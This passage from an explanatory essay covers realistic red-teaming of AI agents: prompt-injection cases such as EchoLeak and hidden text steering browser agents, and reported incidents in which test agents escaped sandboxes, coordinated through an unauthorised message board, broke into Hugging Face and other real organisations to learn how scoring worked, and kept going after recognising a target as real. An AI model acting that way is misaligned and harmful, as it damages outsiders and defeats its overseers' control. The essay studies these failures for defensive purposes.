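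A public challenge can also end with no successes, as in one Willison wrote about in June 2026, where people made 6,000 failed attempts to hack an AI assistant. He still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed. Most people who try a public challenge spend little time on it, and 6,000 casual attempts may include fewer different ideas than a month's work by one expert.

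### Faults that outsiders disclosed

Some of the best evidence about products comes from researchers who examine them without being asked, where the law allows it. EchoLeak was a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. Copilot could treat text in a specially written email as instructions, so an outsider could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft patched the fault after its discovery in 2025. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, give it as an example of what can happen when an assistant has access to company data.

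The attack needed no click, so a warning about suspicious links would not have helped. The fault also depended on the connection between the email, the company's data and a way to send that data out, which a test of the model alone would not have included. The patch fixed this product but not the underlying weakness, which other assistants that read email share.

Soon after Atlas launched, researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google document could change the agent's behaviour, as Nolan reported. In June 2026, six months after OpenAI's update, the security company LayerX got Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers to bypass their guardrails, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. This shows that OpenAI's internal attacker had missed some attacks or that the fixes did not cover all the ones it found, though the update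 may still have stopped many others.

Since 1995, browsers have followed the same-origin policy, which prevents one website from reading another's data. An agent that can see all the user's open accounts can get around this rule by reading one site and passing what it finds to another. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study that tested seven browsers with agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent bypass the policy, so a protection that ordinary software used to enforce now depends on whether a model recognises the injection. The tests took place in late January and early February, so the results may no longer describe the browsers people are using.

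## Harm from the tests themselves, and how it is limited

Realistic tests sometimes cause real damage because they give the agent the means to do it. An agent can't take back an email it has sent, and there may be no copy of a file it deletes. If testers use real customer records, a successful attack can expose them to people who shouldn't see them. Hostile text can stay in the agent's memory or in a shared document and mislead someone who uses the agent weeks later. An agent that keeps retrying a request can overload a service that other people need. The damage can also reach outsiders who never agreed to the test and don't know about it.

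Most of these things happened in July 2026, during a single set of tests at OpenAI.

### A hacking test that reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not how well an agent resisted attacks in its workflow. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran it with reduced safeguards to find the limits of what its models could do. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out the same month.

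The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. Instead, they set up an unauthorised message board, got online and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several groups of machines. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents also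 used four accounts on four other online services.

Hugging Face responded to the intrusion without knowing it was a test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company found no tampering with the public models or datasets, but still advised users to replace their access tokens. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safety guardrails blocked the work, so they switched to an open-weight Chinese model.

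The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right flag through a shortcut, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and thought the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked.

Impossible tasks made things worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI now wants to reward agents for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping safely. These rewards should also help with other kinds of test, because a realistic environment will often contain something that doesn't work.

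### The warnings OpenAI had

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
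| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared internal service, and staff found that it had been compromised | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the runs, and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

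The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff had traced the activity to the right test and could have stopped it, so better detection would not have been enough without a rule requiring them to stop it.

OpenAI has since written one. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It is moving risky code into more isolated virtual machines, with two separate layers of network controls, and building tools to shut down a whole category of tests at once. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged early on that its stricter controls would slow research.

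According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so this result is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. Speed is also a concern. OpenAI aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of finding a problem, so a full 30 minutes of investigation would bring the delay to about an hour. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over 108 hours, or about 160 an hour. Most of them failed, but an hour could still be long enough for serious damage.

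Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They could read about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour, not the quality of the safeguards or planned fixes.

### When a model takes a real company for part of the test

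The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

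Anthropic had told these agents they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open, so the agents could reach the internet without having to escape.

In four of the runs, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In every run it eventually identified the system as real, but continued. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It had considered that this might be the real internet but rejected the idea, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. A newer research model broke into a third organisation's application, but stopped when it identified the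 target as real.

Anthropic regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, but also says Mythos 5 should not have gone to such lengths. Both judgments seem right, since the open connection was a human mistake and two of the three models had good reason to doubt what they had been told.

The incidents also complicate the case for realistic tests. Testers put convincing companies and websites into a simulation so that the agent will take them seriously. But an agent that has learned to expect convincing fakes may treat a real company as fake too. More realism won't solve this, and could make it harder for an agent to notice that it has left the simulation.

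### Red-teaming tools that can be attacked

The software that carries out a test can give attackers a way in. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents that look for security holes in other systems. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues asked what would happen if the owner of the system under test was hostile and fought back.

In 10 of the 12 cases, the hostile owner could then compromise the computer of the person running the test. Three of those tools had no sandbox, and the other seven had sandboxes that failed to contain the attack. Many tools also exposed access keys for paid AI models. The researchers had turned on the strongest optional protections, yet the attack worked almost every time, even with leading models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

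A company that tests its own agent is in less danger, because it controls the target. Pasquini and colleagues gave their attacker full control of the target system, so their results don't show what someone could do with a single hostile web page. But a red-teaming tool often holds passwords, attack methods and a list of unfixed faults, which makes it worth attacking. The researchers recommend designing these tools as though the model inside will behave maliciously, and keeping secrets and the operator's machine out of its reach. This would also limit the damage if the model made a mistake.

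### Safeguards and their cost in realism

Isolation does the most to protect outsiders. NVIDIA and Lakera's framework, for example, keeps its attacking agent in a sandbox with no outside connection. But an agent without the web can't do much of its normal work, so OpenAI had allowed limited connections in some of its tests. After Anthropic's incidents, Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture said in CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that completely isolating tests was no longer really optional. Anthropic has not committed to complete isolation, and wants a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk.

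The choice is easier for most workflow tests than for hacking tests, because replicas can stand in for the services an agent uses. If a task needs the web, testers can provide saved pages. Before the agent starts, they should try to connect to outside systems from the sandbox, because Anthropic and Irregular both mistakenly believed that theirs was closed.

Dummy accounts and data protect real people's privacy if the agent leaks what it finds. They still need some care, because an invented company may share its name with a real one, and an invented email address may belong to somebody. However, made-up records tend to be tidier than real ones. A mailbox with ten years of newsletters, duplicate contacts and half-finished conversations could confuse an agent in ways that a new mailbox wouldn't.

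Planted markers help testers find leaks. A marker might be a fake password or customer record that nobody has a reason to use. An alarm goes off if someone tries the password or the record appears in outgoing traffic. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception to its research systems. Markers barely reduce the test's realism if they look like the data around them. However, they detect a leak only after it has started, and they miss any leak that doesn't include a marker.

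Testers can also block dangerous actions or make them reversible. They can hold outgoing emails for approval, use a payment service's test mode, or save a copy of the system to restore later. As in shadow mode, testers can't see what would have happened after a blocked action. They can see this if they let the action run and then restore the saved copy, but restoring only undoes changes inside the system and can't recall an email that has already reached a stranger.

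An agent may limit its own actions, but testers can't count on that. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the intruding agent asked for a dry run whenever it sent a destructive command to a cloud service. A dry run simulates the action without carrying it out, and nothing forced the agent to request one.

Spending limits cap the money, time or computing power that an agent can use. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. It had allowed some of them far more than its customers can buy, to measure the most that the models could do, and a limit would have made that measurement less useful. A workflow test is more realistic with the same limit that customers have, though it may still miss an attack that takes weeks.

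In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions from its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. Testers have to remove these safeguards to find out what a model can do without them, but when testing whether a product is safe, they should leave them on for at least some runs. Those runs are safer and closer to what users will experience.

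A stop switch has to work from outside the agent, and the people watching need to know who may use it. Stopping the agent early hides what it would have done later. On a live system, stopping early can also leave a job half finished, such as an order that the agent has paid for but not recorded. Testers can decide beforehand how they will finish or undo each kind of job.

Clean-up means removing everything the test left behind, including memories, planted documents, new accounts and extra permissions. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Anything left behind can be dangerous long after a test. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left, and used them to regain administrator access.

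Deleting files may not be enough if the model has also learned from them. When OpenAI rebuilt its shared service in early July, it wiped the message board. Agents built a new one on 8 July, the day after hacking tests resumed. The model behind them had been trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the habit of communicating through improvised channels. Developers who train models on records from red-team tests need to check what the models learn from those records.

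Thorough clean-up can conflict with tests of memory, which need false entries to last. Testers can let state build up for as long as the test requires in a copy of the environment that nobody else uses, then delete the copy.

Written rules of engagement specify which systems are in scope, what the testers may do to them, when the test runs and whom to call if it goes wrong. Anthropic told Claude to find the flag but set no limits on where to look. The company thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such limits make a test less realistic, because real attackers don't have them, and the agent can tell from a detailed list that it is in a test.

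Rules in a prompt also work only if the agent follows them. One OpenAI agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside the intended scope, but that it still served the goal. Other agents read the message board and refused to take part. The network therefore has to enforce the limits set in the prompt.

### Permission and the law

A company can authorize attacks only on what it controls. If its assistant runs on one firm's cloud, uses another's email service and reads messages from the public, a live test may need agreement from several parties.

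Finance has a working model for this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. Hired attackers imitate criminals or hostile states and attack the live systems behind the firm's critical functions. A small control team knows about the test, but the staff who defend the systems do not, which keeps their response realistic.

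In return, DORA imposes strict conditions. Regulators check the scope of the test, outside testers must have insurance, and the firm must control the risks to its data, its services and other firms. If the test includes a supplier's systems, the firm must involve the supplier. Developers who want to test agents in production could copy most of these conditions. But DORA also relies on testers who understand an agreement and can be held to it, which is harder to copy with an AI attacker. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that one may not stay within the limits set for it.

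The EU's AI Act sets conditions for testing certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, in the real world before they go on the market. The developer must get a test plan approved by the authorities, and the test can normally last no more than six months. In most cases, the people involved must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An attack that depends on surprise would be hard to run under these rules unless participants agreed in advance to some deception. The rules would usually not cover an ordinary office assistant.

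The Act is less clear about a test that was supposed to stay in the laboratory. It exempts research and testing on a model before its release, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI designed its test to run in a sandbox, but it actually took place on Hugging Face's servers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

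The argument for an exemption looks stronger for OpenAI's research model, which was never going to be released, than for GPT-5.6 Sol. But developers remove safeguards from their most capable models during internal tests, so a broad exemption would leave the law weakest where an escape could do the most harm.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of that report, says that regulators did so because they found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the EU was assessing the companies' answers. Formal investigations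 could begin that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face incident but might not have required OpenAI to report it. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the government's orders, and to report certain serious events. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the reporting duty excludes events during red-teaming and other structured testing. The draft dates from 13 July, before OpenAI or Hugging Face had said anything in public. A better rule would depend on whether the harm spread beyond the test.

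Reporting incidents matters because victims may have no other way to find out about them. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, tried to notify the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it still hadn't reached one of them. The Record noted that the incidents raised questions about liability and disclosure as well as containment.

Existing criminal law is hard to apply to incidents like this one. The main offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, require intentional access. A prosecutor would have to address the fact that OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a sandbox and no person there chose to enter Hugging Face's systems. Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the act, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. The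 comparison is weak on the question of intent, because Robert Morris released his program onto other people's computers on purpose.

The same law can discourage outsiders who look for faults in good faith. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research designed to avoid harm. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits. It is also aimed at security flaws, so it may not cover research on other kinds of bad behaviour by an AI system.

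*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Such a promise would help a researcher who wants to test an assistant with a planted email. But it would bind only the developer, so the researcher would still need to use their own accounts and invented data. If the test exposed a real customer's medical records, the promise would not stop that customer from suing.
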